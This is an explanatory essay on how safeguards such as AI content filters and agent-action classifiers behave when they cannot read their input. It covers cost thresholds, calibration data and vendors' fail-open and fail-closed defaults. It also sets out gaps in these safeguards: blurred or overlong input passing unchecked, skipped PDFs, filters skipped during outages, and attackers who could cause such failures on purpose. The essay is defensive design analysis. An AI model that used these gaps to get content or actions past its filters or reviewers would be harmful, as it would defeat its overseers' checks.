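# Fail-Open and Fail-Closed Defaults When a Safeguard Cannot Trust Its Inputs

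## What a safeguard does when it cannot read its input

A safeguard is a check that can stop, limit or flag an action or a piece of content. Examples include virus scanners, railway signals and the filters around AI chatbots. Most safeguards have no direct access to what they check and depend on other components to detect or interpret it. A virus scanner relies on software that unpacks files, a railway signal on circuits that detect trains, and an image filter on a program that turns pixels into words or labels. These components make up the safeguard's upstream perception. They sometimes crash, run out of time, or return a doubtful or wrong answer.

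A safeguard that cannot read its input has no sound basis for a verdict, so its default determines what happens to the request. A *fail-open* default lets the request or action go ahead when the safeguard cannot complete its check, while a *fail-closed* default stops it. Railway and nuclear engineers faced this choice long before software developers did. People who build guardrails, which are safeguards that screen the inputs, outputs or actions of an AI model, now face it too.

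### A blurred page

A user uploads a scanned letter for an AI assistant to read, and one page is blurred because the paper moved in the scanner. Software opens the file and produces an image of each page, and text recognition extracts the words. A classifier, a model trained to sort text into categories, scores how likely those words are to be harmful. A rule compares the score with a threshold, then passes the letter to the assistant or blocks it.

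The sharp pages go through as designed. On the blurred page, text recognition may stop with an error or exceed its time limit, which at least leaves a record of the failure. It may also finish normally but return nothing or the wrong characters. In *When Harness Beats Scale, and When Reading Beats Both* (2026), a study of question answering over degraded scans, the text-recognition program Tesseract turned the printed label "b06:" into strings like "0%:", which no longer matched the correct identifiers. Text recognition may even return fluent text that was never on the page. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that the text-recognition model its developers used to convert documents into training text for a language model sometimes generates text from an empty page.

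An empty string gets a low score from the classifier because it contains nothing harmful. Scrambled characters usually score low too, since they rarely spell out anything the classifier learned to catch. Invented text could be about anything, but there is no reason to expect it to reproduce a harmful sentence that the blur hid. The rule checks only for harm in the text it receives, so it passes the letter when the score is under the threshold, even though nobody decided that unreadable pages should pass.

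A page too blurred for text recognition can still do damage, because an assistant that also looks at the page image may make out the missed words. In the study of degraded scans, Tesseract's text recognition fell to a score of zero for identifying the right evidence, while a vision-language model (one that takes images as well as text) scored perfectly on the same measure and pages. A safeguard that relies on text recognition could therefore pass instructions that the assistant can read and follow.

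### Four results in two boxes

A check on the page can end in four ways, and software often has room to record only two.

| Result | What happened | What a "violation found" field holds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checked and clean | The classifier received the page's words and scored them as harmless | No |
| Checked and harmful | The classifier received the page's words and scored them as harmful | Yes |
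| Checked with low confidence | The text was doubtful, or the score fell close to the threshold | Yes or no, depending on where the threshold sits |
| Not examined | No usable text from the page reached the classifier | Usually no |

The last row is misleading. "No violation found" is literally true of a page the classifier never received, but anyone who reads the log later will take it to mean that the page was clean.

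Code can easily mistake a failed check for a passed one. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a filter that checks developers' prompts to AI coding tools for confidential data. Its classifier returns a decision and a list of the categories the prompt violates, which is empty for an allowed prompt. If a program started with an empty list and checked only that list, it would allow the prompt when the classifier crashed. PolicyGuard avoids this by requiring an explicit decision. It blocks the prompt if the response is late, malformed or absent, or contains a decision value that the program does not recognise.

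GCVE's *Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open')*, a page of a public vulnerability database, lists a June 2026 advisory about OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. The code that connects OpenClaw to the chat service Mattermost "could fall open when channel type was missing", which means a blank field could have the same effect as a permission. The publisher later withdrew the advisory because it duplicated another one.

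Statistics can go wrong the same way. Suppose the operator of the document assistant publishes the share of uploads that contained a violation. If unread pages count as clean, that share falls as text recognition gets worse, so the service looks safer when the safeguard is reading less. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026), a study of AI agents that carry out tasks with tools, avoids this problem by leaving a run out of the violation rate if the judge found no violation but could not settle whether the run was safe. The study separately tracks how much of the data could be judged, because a violation rate is hard to interpret without that figure.

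### The terms, and why they confuse

Besides failing open or closed, a system can *fail stale*, which means it keeps using the last data known to be good when it cannot use new data. For example, a filter that cannot download today's list of dangerous websites can keep using yesterday's. How well this works depends on how quickly the data goes out of date, and it does not help with the blurred letter, which has no earlier version.

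A *safe state* is one a system can stay in without causing the harm it is meant to prevent. LibreTexts' *Tolerating Active Faults*, part of a textbook by Jerome Saltzer and Frans Kaashoek, gives the example of a traffic-light controller that detects a fault in its own sequencer and switches to blinking red in all directions. This delays drivers but prevents a false green light. For the document assistant, the nearest equivalent is to hold the letter and ask for a clearer scan. This is safe as far as harmful content is concerned, but it may not be safe for a user who needs an answer in the next ten minutes.

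A default also differs from a backup in that it matters once the backups have run out, or where there never were any. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), a paper on safety at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, distinguishes fault tolerance, where spare or differently built components keep a protective function available after one of them breaks, from fail-safe behaviour, where the system withdraws the permit to operate. The permit illustrates a fail-closed default, since operation requires it continuously and a broken sensor or a cut cable removes it.

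The vocabulary is confusing, partly because the trades it comes from use the same words for opposite things. An open valve lets fluid through, while an open circuit stops the current. Software follows the valve usage, so a filter that fails open lets traffic through.

"Fail-safe" has two opposite meanings. Lock makers use it for an electric door lock that unlocks in a power cut, which lets people escape a fire but also lets thieves take the stock. They call a lock that stays locked fail-secure. It protects the property, but the people inside depend on a mechanical handle to get out. In computer security, "fail-safe" often means that access stops. Shirey (2007), in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, lists both meanings. One protects the secure state even if the failure damages something; the other protects data, property and life even if the failure compromises security. Shirey calls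 them "opposing design alternatives" and tells writers of internet standards not to use the term without defining it. Vendors of AI filters have added conflicting names of their own.

A single door can have both defaults. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* illustrates the security idea with a shop's emergency exit, which people inside can use in an emergency but outsiders cannot use to enter. The label "fail-open" or "fail-closed" is therefore not enough to describe a safeguard usefully. The description should also include what proceeds or stops and what harm the default is meant to prevent.

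### The 1975 rule

Computer security has long preferred fail-closed defaults. The classic statement of this preference is in Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which sets out eight design principles for protecting stored information. One of these, "fail-safe defaults", is to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." Saltzer and Schroeder credit the idea to a 1965 suggestion by E. Glaser. Under this principle, the system denies access by default and identifies the conditions under which to grant it.

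They argue that the designers of a large system will fail to think properly about some of the objects they are protecting, and that it is safer to refuse access to those objects. Errors are also easier to notice in a mechanism that grants permission, because they tend to shut out someone who should have had access, and that person soon finds out. An error in a mechanism that works by exclusion tends to let in someone who should have been refused, which may never be noticed in normal use.

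MITRE, which maintains a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, still cites the 1975 paper in its entry *Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open')*. MITRE says designers usually ignore the paper's advice because they want the product to "fail functional", to keep administration and support costs down. It warns that, at the least, failing open gives administrators a false sense of security.

Saltzer and Schroeder's rule applies only in part to the blurred page. A filter that passes everything except what it recognises as harmful works by exclusion, and it fails as they feared, by silently letting harmful material through. Its designer can reverse this so that a letter passes only if there is a record that the classifier received every page and scored each one as clean. A page that yielded no text then stops the letter. Another of their eight principles supports the same design, because it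 requires a check on every access to every object, and a page that skipped the classifier has not been checked.

The page that yielded *doubtful* text is a different case. Saltzer and Schroeder were writing about access rights, which the computer's own records settle. If a user's name is not on the list of authorised people, refusal is correct as well as cautious. No such list exists for letters. The classifier estimates harm from words, so some doubt remains even when every component is working. The rule doesn't specify how low a score must be before it counts as permission. A stricter threshold blocks more harmless letters (false positives) but lets through fewer harmful ones (false negatives).

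The argument also depends on refusal being harmless and easy to correct. When a system wrongly locks someone out of a file, an administrator can correct the access list. When a filter wrongly blocks a letter, someone has to read the letter to find out that the block was a mistake. If it was a hospital letter and the patient needed it explained that evening, the delay has already done damage. Saltzer's later writing with Kaashoek is less absolute about what a system should do after a fault. LibreTexts' *Wrapping Up Reliability*, from the same textbook as the traffic-light example, says that a radiation therapy machine, a deep-space probe, a telephone switch and an airline booking system all need to tolerate faults, "but in quite different forms".

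### Reported and silent failure

The defaults described so far apply only when the safeguard gets some signal that its input is bad. Saltzer and Kaashoek write in LibreTexts that a procedure can cope only with faults that the system detects. They call a component *fail-fast* if it reports at its interface that something has gone wrong. Text recognition that returns "page unreadable" is fail-fast, and the rule downstream can then pass the input, block it or ask for another scan. If text recognition instead returns a neat paragraph of invented words, the rule gets no sign of a fault, so neither a fail-open nor a fail-closed default takes effect.

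Even *PolicyGuard*, which has a strict design, fails closed only when an error is detectable. Its listed triggers for blocking are a timeout, a response that the program cannot parse, a network or service error, and an unrecognised decision. A well-formed "allow" based on a misreading of the prompt still goes through.

This kind of silent failure can be total. *KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026) describes an experimental classifier, not used in any clinic, that sorts patients' messages in Kinyarwanda by medical urgency. Bayizere found that if someone ships the model without its tokenizer, the component that cuts text into units the model can process, the model still loads without an error. It then gives roughly the same output for any message, an estimate of how common each urgency level is in general. The output looks like ordinary, well-formed probabilities, and nothing in it shows that the model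 could not read the message. Bayizere caught the fault only by checking a property against something outside the model.

Models that read images directly do not reliably report trouble reading them either. In *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?*, Oamen, Osei and colleagues (2026) asked eight models about labels in scientific charts that had been blurred and could not be inferred from the rest of the chart. GPT-5.2 made up an answer in 96% of cases. In one, the hidden label was "Academic Funding" and the model answered "Customer Support", which appeared nowhere in the chart. Gemini 3.1 Pro admitted uncertainty in 71% of cases, and no other model did so in more than 19%. Newer models have replaced both, so the percentages are probably out of date, and results on charts may not carry over to letters. I still expect one part of the result to last. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were almost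 equally good at describing charts they could see, so a developer who chose between them on accuracy alone would have had no warning that they differed so much in admitting uncertainty.

Before a designer chooses a default, Saltzer and Kaashoek's textbook calls for changing the system until it can detect every error that is likely enough to matter. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives an example for scanned pages. The text-recognition model can produce words from an empty page, so the developers inspect the page image instead of relying on the text. They also discard documents whose average confidence score is below 0.8. An average works for cleaning training data, where losing or keeping one odd page does little harm. But a safeguard that used the same average could pass a long letter with one illegible page, because the clear pages would raise the average.

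The same developers built a detector for another fault, in which text recognition gets stuck and repeats itself. It caught 92% of the faulty output and wrongly flagged only 0.06% of clean pages. A default that depended on the detector would have treated the unflagged 8% of faulty output as ordinary text.

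## Choosing a default from costs, base rates and confidence

Once a safeguard can detect that it has failed to read an input, its designer can compare the expected harm of failing open with that of failing closed. This requires estimating how likely the unread input is to be harmful, how bad it would be to allow a harmful input, and how bad it would be to block a harmless one.

### From costs to a threshold

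Call the probability of harm p. Passing a harmful input costs H, blocking a harmless one costs B, and correct decisions cost nothing. If the safeguard passes an input, the expected cost is p × H, because the loss occurs only when the input is harmful. If it blocks, the expected cost is (1 − p) × B. Blocking is cheaper when

p × H > (1 − p) × B.

Moving the terms that contain p to one side gives p × (B + H) > B, so the safeguard should block when

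p > B / (B + H).

Suppose the operator of the document assistant judges that passing a harmful letter is 200 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, so H = 200 and B = 1. The threshold is then 1/201, or just under 0.5%, so the assistant should block even a letter that is 99% likely to be harmless.

Banks do something similar. Elkan (2001) points out in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that a bank can rationally refuse a large card payment even though it is probably legitimate. The paper also derives the threshold in a more general form. Costs can include wasted time and the severity of an illness as well as money.

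Elkan warns against measuring costs from different starting points. One public dataset on bank loans assigned a cost of 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to refusing a bad one, although the bank's cash is the same after either refusal. The same mistake is easy to make with letters. If a user's wait counts as a cost when the filter blocks a letter, it also has to count when the letter is queued for a person to read.

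### Adding a third option

The assistant could instead ask for a clearer scan or send the letter to a person, at a cost of r per case. For now, this analysis assumes that either step always settles the question correctly, although real reviewers make mistakes. The expected cost is then p × H for passing the letter, (1 − p) × B for blocking it, and r for requesting a scan or review. The safeguard should choose the action with the lowest expected cost, so it passes the letter when p is below r/H, blocks it when p is above 1 − r/B, and requests a scan or review in between.

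If a new scan costs 0.1, the assistant passes letters with less than a 0.05% chance of being harmful, blocks those above 90% and requests a new scan of the rest. The middle band narrows as the scan's cost, r, rises, and vanishes when r reaches BH/(B + H), which is 0.995 here. A new scan is therefore never worthwhile if it costs as much as wrongly blocking a harmless letter.

Chow worked out the best use of such an option for pattern-recognition systems in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) writes out Chow's rule for two classes, with every mistake costing 1 and every abstention costing c. The system picks one class when its probability is above 1 − c, picks the other when that probability is below c, and abstains in between. Setting H = B = 1 and r = c in the document example gives the same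 limits. With c = 0.2, the system makes the same choice at 88% as at 96%, since both are above 80%. "Reject" in this literature means abstain, so the filter may still pass a letter that the classifier "rejected".

Many operators cannot estimate what a review costs. Later work on selective classification, the study of classifiers that may abstain, gives them other ways to set the cutoff. It measures coverage, the share of inputs on which the classifier gives a verdict, and selective risk, the average loss on those verdicts. An operator can fix a maximum selective risk and seek the highest coverage, or fix a minimum coverage and seek the lowest selective risk. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, prove that both approaches lead to the same kind of strategy as Chow's: accept a verdict when its expected loss is below a cutoff and abstain when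 it is above. A team that can read 500 letters a day can therefore set the cutoff so that the classifier abstains on about that many.

### Unreadability as evidence

For an unreadable letter the classifier has no useful score to offer, so p has to come from somewhere else. Bayes' rule supplies it:

P(harmful given unreadable) = P(unreadable given harmful) × P(harmful) / P(unreadable).

Suppose the assistant receives 100,000 uploaded letters, and 100 of them (0.1%) are harmful. If scanners blur letters at random and make 2% of them unreadable, 2 of the unreadable letters are harmful and 1,998 are harmless. An unreadable letter is then no more likely to be harmful than any other, so p stays at the base rate of 0.1%.

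Suppose people who send harmful letters learn that the assistant passes whatever it cannot read, so they make half of theirs unreadable. The pile now holds 50 harmful letters and the same 1,998 harmless ones.

| | Random blurring | Attackers blur half of the harmful letters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful letters in the unreadable pile | 2 | 50 |
| Harmless letters in the unreadable pile | 1,998 | 1,998 |
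| Probability that an unreadable letter is harmful | 0.1% | 2.4% |
| Cost of passing the pile | 400 | 10,000 |
| Cost of blocking the pile | 1,998 | 1,998 |
| Cost of asking for new scans at 0.1 each | 200 | 205 |

Passing is the cheaper default in the first case and blocking is cheaper in the second, although the costs and the share of harmful uploads are the same in both. The only difference is that in the second case someone can cause the failure. Blocking becomes cheaper when the pile contains about 10 harmful letters, or when a harmful letter is five times as likely as a harmless one to be unreadable. An operator can use that ratio without knowing exactly how many attackers there are.

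The usual monitoring would miss the change, because the share of unreadable uploads rises only from 2.00% to 2.05%, too little to notice on a chart of text-recognition errors. To detect the change, the operator has to find out what some of the unreadable letters contained.

Past data can also mislead an operator who has already switched to blocking. Attackers gain nothing by blurring letters that the assistant will block, so they stop, and almost all the unreadable letters are harmless again. Passing then seems like the better default. The operator should consider how attackers would behave under each default, since the current data reflects only their behaviour under blocking.

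New scans cost less than either default in the table, and their cost barely changes when attackers arrive. This advantage depends on the price per scan. At 0.5 each, new scans would cost 1,000 under random blurring, which is more than passing the pile.

### When several checks run in a row

Each fail-closed check that a service depends on adds to its expected downtime. The cloud-computing company AWS calls a component a "hard dependency" if its interruption also interrupts the system that calls it, and a fail-closed check is a hard dependency by design. Suppose a service has five such checks, each working 99.9% of the time and failing independently of the others. All five are working about 99.5% of the time (0.999⁵), so the service is down about 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. AWS re:Post's *Understanding Application SLA* gives the same 99.5% for five services and 99.0% for ten.

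Google's *The Calculus of Service Availability* (Treynor, Dahlin and colleagues, 2017) recommends that each critical dependency offer one more "nine" of availability than the service that relies on it. A service that promises 99.99% would need checks that work 99.999% of the time. The paper lists failing open as one way to relax this requirement.

With five fail-open checks, the service stays up, and about 0.5% of requests miss at least one check. Out of 100,000 uploads, that is 499 letters, including an average of 0.5 harmful ones. At the prices used above, blocking all 499 costs about 499, while passing them costs at most 100, and less if one of the remaining checks catches the harmful letter. So for random outages, passing is better by the same factor of five as for random blurring. Here too, blocking is better if an attacker can cause an outage or simply notices one.

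Independence is a strong assumption, because five checks that share one text-recognition service will tend to fail together. If they always did, the fail-closed service would be up 99.9% of the time, which is better than before, but the fail-open service would pass 0.1% of letters with no check at all. The individual figures are also uncertain. AWS's *Availability with dependencies* notes that components often exceed their stated targets and treats the multiplied figure as "a rough order of magnitude calculation".

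### How well guardrail scores are calibrated

For a letter that text recognition did read, p usually comes from the classifier's score. The threshold is useful only if that score is calibrated, meaning that stated confidence matches how often the answer is right. Researchers commonly measure calibration with expected calibration error. They group a model's verdicts by stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. If a guardrail is right 80% of the time when it reports 95% confidence, that group has a gap of 15 percentage points.

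*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guardrails built on language models on 12 public datasets. The lowest average error was 14.4% for users' prompts and 11.4% for models' responses. Most of the guardrails it examined closely were overconfident, with the majority of verdicts at 90% to 100% confidence.

Newer guardrails have much the same problem. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) tested 13 of them on seven benchmarks that they had kept out of the training of their own model, LLaDA-Guard. Average errors ranged from 8.8%, for LLaDA-Guard, to 25.8%. The same guardrail's error could vary widely between benchmarks, as a selection of the 13 shows.

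| Guardrail | Average calibration error | Best benchmark | Worst benchmark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 8.8% | 1.9% | 16.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 9.5% | 2.5% | 26.6% |
| WildGuard 7B | 10.9% | 2.1% | 23.8% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.8% | 3.2% | 26.9% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 25.8% | 3.3% | 65.4% |

All five did best on the same benchmark, so a developer who tested only on that one would have thought any of them was well calibrated. Granite Guardian's worst result came on harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about killing a mosquito. Accuracy did not reliably predict calibration. Qwen3Guard 8B had the best average score for ranking harmful text above harmless text, but LLaDA-Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard all had lower calibration errors.

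Errors of this size make it very hard to apply a 0.5% threshold directly to a score. In the document example, the decision depends on whether the chance of harm is 0.1% or 2.4%, but the scores are typically off by around ten percentage points or more.

The proportion of harmful examples in a guardrail's training data also distorts its scores. Lek and colleagues trained LLaDA-Guard on equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples, and its standard cutoff assumes that the two are equally common. In the document example, only one upload in a thousand is harmful. Elkan proves a formula for converting a probability from one base rate to another. It converts a score of 90% from a classifier trained on half harmful text to a probability of about 0.9% in service. The 0.5% threshold then corresponds to a score of about 83%, so the usual cutoff of 50% would block too many harmless letters. The formula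 assumes that only the proportions have changed and that harmful letters in service look like the harmful examples in training, but attackers try to make theirs look different.

Their effect shows up in the tests by Liu and colleagues. On prompts designed to get past safety measures, WildGuard scored 92.8% on F1, which combines the share of harmful material a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Its calibration error on the same prompts was 34.9%. An operator could reasonably trust its verdicts there but not its probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a guide to small models that make fast decisions, describes a general pattern in which calibration decays faster than accuracy as data change. In its worked example the model becomes underconfident, so an operator cannot fix the problem in advance by lowering every score.

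Liu and colleagues also gave the guardrails a prompt consisting of a single space, which is close to what a classifier receives when text recognition finds nothing. WildGuard assigned a 99.5% probability that the prompt was safe, while Aegis-Guard-Defensive assigned 29.4%. If a developer sends empty text to the classifier, the installed model therefore determines the default, which is to fail open with WildGuard and probably to fail closed with Aegis-Guard-Defensive.

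Recalibration helps a little. The simplest method, temperature scaling, divides a model's raw scores by a constant to lower its confidence. It lowered WildGuard's average error on prompts from 14.4% to 14.0%. Another method, which corrects for the model's response to blank text, raised the error to 24.1%, although it helped most of the other guardrails. Liu and colleagues conclude that no single method fully solves the problem. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate cutoff for each class.

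### Using scores that are wrong but in the right order

A badly calibrated score can still rank inputs usefully. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, Microsoft, 2026) trained separate models to predict whether a guardrail's verdict was correct. It used three guardrails and 13 datasets, and tested each predictor on a dataset held out from its training. The predicted probabilities were poorly calibrated, with an error of 20.6% at best, but on average, verdicts with higher predicted probabilities were more often correct.

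Abstention based on that order reduced errors but left most examples undecided. Without it, the guardrails were wrong on 33% to 44% of the pooled examples. Even with the best predictor for each guardrail, keeping the error among accepted verdicts to 10% meant accepting only 24% to 36% of them. The rest would have to go to a stronger model or a person. These were fairly small open models on deliberately hard test sets, so a commercial filter on ordinary traffic may do much better. Still, the third option costs r for every case referred, and those cases can be most of the traffic.

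A guardrail can look accurate because it abstains so often. *UniGuard* (2026) compares two versions of a small guardrail, one trained for calibration and one not. Each gives a verdict only above a confidence threshold tuned on development data. The version not trained for calibration was accurate on the cases it accepted, but on new kinds of input it would have deferred most cases. Accuracy figures for a guardrail that abstains should therefore be reported with its coverage, the share of cases it decides.

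Faulkner and colleagues advise setting cutoffs from tested results and disregarding the absolute probabilities. This takes labelled examples, sometimes a great many. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Available Guardrails* how many a developer needs to certify that at least 90% of accepted outputs are correct, with a 5% risk of certifying wrongly. If the true error rate is 5%, 179 accepted examples give an 80% chance of certification. Certifying fifty groups separately, such as languages, takes 450 examples for each. If the true error rate is 9%, close to the permitted 10%, each group needs 13,407. The guarantee holds only while new inputs come from the same distribution as the examples.

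Similarly, to be 95% sure that fewer than 0.5% of unreadable letters are harmful, the operator of the document assistant must obtain clear copies of about 600 of them, chosen at random, and find none harmful. Even if the true rate is 0.1%, a sample of that size has a 45% chance of containing at least one harmful letter, and the operator would then have to check more. Attackers are also the least likely to send a clear copy on request, so the operator cannot assume that letters are harmless when no copy arrives.

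### Arguing for each default

The case for failing open is strong when failures are accidental and harm is rare and limited. Under random blurring, 999 of every 1,000 letters that the assistant blocks are harmless, so blocking by default almost only affects ordinary users. B = 1 may also be too low for the harm of a wrongful block. If the letters are mostly hospital letters and B = 10, blocking the pile does 19,980 units of harm, and passing it does less, even when attackers blur half of their letters.

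One argument for failing closed is that a fail-open default gives attackers a way through that they can use whenever they like. Another is Saltzer and Schroeder's point that wrongful refusals get noticed and wrongful permissions may not, so an operator who estimates harm from its own records will tend to set H too low. That error could change the decision, because under random blurring, passing is the right choice only if H is below 999. Someone who sets H at 2,000 should block, and measuring text recognition can't show which value of H is right.

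The result can also depend on who does the calculation. The operator pays for support calls about blocked letters, but much of the harm from a passed letter may fall on others. If the operator bears only a tenth of that harm, its own H is 20. Passing the attackers' pile then costs the operator 1,000 and blocking it costs 1,998, assuming that it bears the whole cost of wrongful blocks. It will choose to pass the pile, at a total cost to everyone of 10,000. Wrongful blocks also fall more heavily on people with old phones or faint printers, who send more unreadable pages, and a total cost doesn't show that the same users are blocked each time. An operator should at least count blocks by group before it accepts the total.

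### Catastrophic harm

Some people would abandon expected cost when the harm could be catastrophic, and block whenever such harm is a credible possibility. They argue that neither number in the calculation can be trusted. Nobody has a record of past catastrophes from which to estimate p, and multiplying by H turns a small error in p into an enormous one. Expected cost is also an average, which makes more sense for a service that handles thousands of letters and can absorb a few losses than it does when one loss would be irreversible.

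Defenders of expected cost reply that every letter has some chance of causing catastrophe, so a rule that ignored probability would block them all. Including the word "credible" avoids this only by reintroducing an unstated probability threshold. Blocking can also be catastrophic, for example on a line that carries emergency messages, and then precaution doesn't determine whether to block. Expected cost already favours blocking even at low probabilities when H is large. With H at 10 million and B at 1, the threshold is one in 10 million.

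The two camps agree in more cases than this suggests, but they disagree about how to handle uncertainty in p. Suppose the operator has examined 10,000 unreadable letters and found nothing catastrophic. The data alone rule out only rates above about 3 in 10,000. If experts' best guess is one in a billion, passing a letter has an expected cost of 0.01, so an operator who minimises expected cost would pass it. A precautionary operator would use the upper limit of 3 in 10,000, which makes the expected cost 3,000, and would block it. The operator would have to examine about 30 million letters without finding a catastrophic one to bring that limit down to the threshold.

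For irreversible harm, the upper limit seems the better number to use, provided that blocking is not itself catastrophic. An operator who relies on the best guess and is wrong cannot correct the mistake. But the precautionary rule should cover only a short, written list of harms. If every bad outcome counts as a catastrophe, the assistant will block every page it cannot read, including all 1,998 harmless ones.

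## When an AI content filter times out, fails or exceeds its limits

When an operator builds a document assistant on a commercial AI service, the vendor has already decided what happens to a letter if the service's content filter crashes or runs late. The vendor usually describes this default in a few lines of technical documentation. Vendors have chosen different defaults, and OpenAI has chosen opposite ones for two of its own products. Vendors revise these pages often, so each default below comes with the date of the documentation that describes it.

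### Filters that let the request through

Microsoft's Azure cloud runs a content filter alongside the OpenAI models it hosts. The filter checks both the user's prompt and the model's answer. If it finds a harmful prompt, the call fails with an HTTP 400 error. If it removes part of an answer, the `finish_reason` field is set to `content_filter`.

As of April 2026, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, a request completes without filtering when the filter is down or too slow. The response has HTTP status 200, the usual success code, and the same `finish_reason` as text that passed the filter. An error object in the `content_filter_results` field indicates the failure with the message "The contents are not filtered".

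Microsoft advises developers to check for this object. The check is easy to forget because a program that looks only at the status code and `finish_reason` handles every other case correctly. Microsoft's example of a clean response contains no filter results, so the program has to infer from the absence of an error that the filter ran. A program that waits for the whole answer can withhold it if the filter did not run, but one that shows the text as the model writes it may have displayed much of the answer before it receives the error.

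Google's equivalent is Model Armor, which screens prompts and responses for harmful content, sensitive data and prompt injection (text that tries to take control of the model). Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* states that, as of October 2026, Google's platform for AI agents skips Model Armor and continues with the request if Model Armor has an internal error, is temporarily unreachable, or does not exist in the region that handles the request. Google Cloud acknowledges that this can let unscreened prompts and responses through, and says it built the integration for high availability during connection failures.

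In blocking mode, the platform still reports permission and quota errors, and a request fails if it names a template (a saved set of filter settings) that its region does not have. Treating these faults differently from outages is sensible, since a developer can fix a wrong permission but not an outage at Google. That reasoning doesn't fit regions without Model Armor as well. An outage ends, but a developer who relies on project-wide settings and moves a service to such a region could lose the filter on every request.

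OpenAI's Guardrails library lets developers add checks to model calls. If a check fails to run, the program continues by default and receives `tripwire_triggered=False`, according to OpenAI's *Quickstart* as of November 2025. A check that runs and finds nothing returns the same value, so code that reads only this value cannot detect the failure. OpenAI's example of a failure is an invalid model name, so one typo in a configuration file could turn a check off for every request until somebody noticed.

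OpenAI calls this default "Fail-Safe Mode" and the alternative, which raises an exception, "Fail-Secure Mode". The names follow lock makers' usage, so a security engineer who knows Saltzer and Schroeder's "fail-safe defaults" could easily take "Fail-Safe Mode" to mean the opposite.

### Content that a working filter does not read

Model Armor can also leave text unchecked when it is too long. As of August 2026, Google Cloud lists a limit of 10,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or roughly 7,500 English words, for the filters that look for prompt injection, several kinds of harmful content and child sexual abuse material. The filter for sensitive data has a limit of 130,000 tokens, and Model Armor skips any file or text over 4 MB.

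Each filter returns `MATCH_FOUND` if it detects a match, whatever the text's length. Otherwise it returns `NO_MATCH_FOUND` for text within its limit and `EXECUTION_SKIPPED` for text over it. `EXECUTION_SKIPPED` means the filter did not fully examine the text, and the program has to handle that case. A program that blocks only on `MATCH_FOUND` will pass a 12,000-token letter that three of the filters skipped. A 50,000-token file can also get `NO_MATCH_FOUND` from the sensitive-data filter and `EXECUTION_SKIPPED` from the others, so a log that holds one result per file should record the skip.

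Senders control the length of their letters, so overlong letters, like blurred ones, may be harmful more often than the rest. One remedy is to split long text into overlapping pieces, because without the overlap, a harmful sentence cut in half may look harmless in both pieces. With an overlap of 500 tokens, a 130,000-token file needs 14 calls, so Google's default quota of 1,200 calls a minute covers about 85 such files a minute. Splitting still misses harm that depends on passages far apart. Google also offers a real-time streaming mode with no token limit.

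Filters also leave some types of content unscreened, even when they are working properly. Model Armor's integration with the agent platform does not screen documents or uploads such as PDFs, and Google Cloud tells developers to send those to Model Armor directly. If the document assistant sent its PDF letters straight to the model, the filter would examine none of them. Azure's filter does not cover audio models such as Whisper.

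Settings can also create gaps. In June 2026, Microsoft explained that on its Foundry platform, an agent's own guardrail completely replaces the one on the underlying model. If the model's guardrail screens for violence and the agent's guardrail covers only the user's input and the final output, nothing screens for violence in what the agent sends to its tools or gets back from them. A developer can also add certain preview controls to an agent's guardrail even though they have no effect on agents.

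### Safeguards that stop the action

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs commands and edits files on a developer's computer. In its auto mode, a second model called the classifier reviews many of these actions before they happen. In a growing number of sessions, this review runs on Anthropic's server. As of late November 2026, Anthropic says that if the server gives no verdict, Claude Code denies the action "rather than run it unreviewed". This can happen when the check times out, the response ends before the review arrives, or Claude Code cannot read the result.

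If the server does not review the session at all, perhaps because a company's proxy strips out the request for review, Claude Code sends the action to its own classifier. If that classifier is unavailable or returns an unreadable response, the action does not run automatically.

The denial includes the reason the action did not run. It can name a category such as "timed out" or "overloaded", and Anthropic describes a different message for each kind of fault. Sometimes a separate safety filter refuses to process the classifier's request because of something earlier in the conversation. Claude Code then tells the model that the denial is not a judgment that the action is unsafe, and that it should move on to other tasks because a retry would fail too. Before version 2.1.225, the model received the same message as for a genuine block, which might have led it to give up on a harmless command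 or look for a "safer" version.

Failing closed also causes problems. Before Claude Code version 2.1.216, an expired login token made every classifier request fail, and auto mode denied every action it had to check until the token was refreshed. On Amazon's Bedrock service, an account without access to the classifier model gets a denial on every retry. To keep an agent from retrying forever, Claude Code now stops the turn after ten responses in a row without a server verdict. If a conversation is too long for Claude Code's own classifier, an interactive session asks the user to approve the action, while an unattended run does not perform it.

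OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox that restricts its access to files and the network. When it requests an action outside the sandbox, an optional feature called Auto-review sends the request to a separate reviewer agent. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* (May 2026) says that the system fails closed if it cannot build the reviewer's prompt, run the review or parse the answer. An action whose review times out does not run either, but the Codex app labels it "Timed out" rather than "Denied". OpenAI's *Auto-review*, from the same month, adds that Codex tells the main agent that a timeout alone does not prove the action unsafe. Codex ends the turn after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews.

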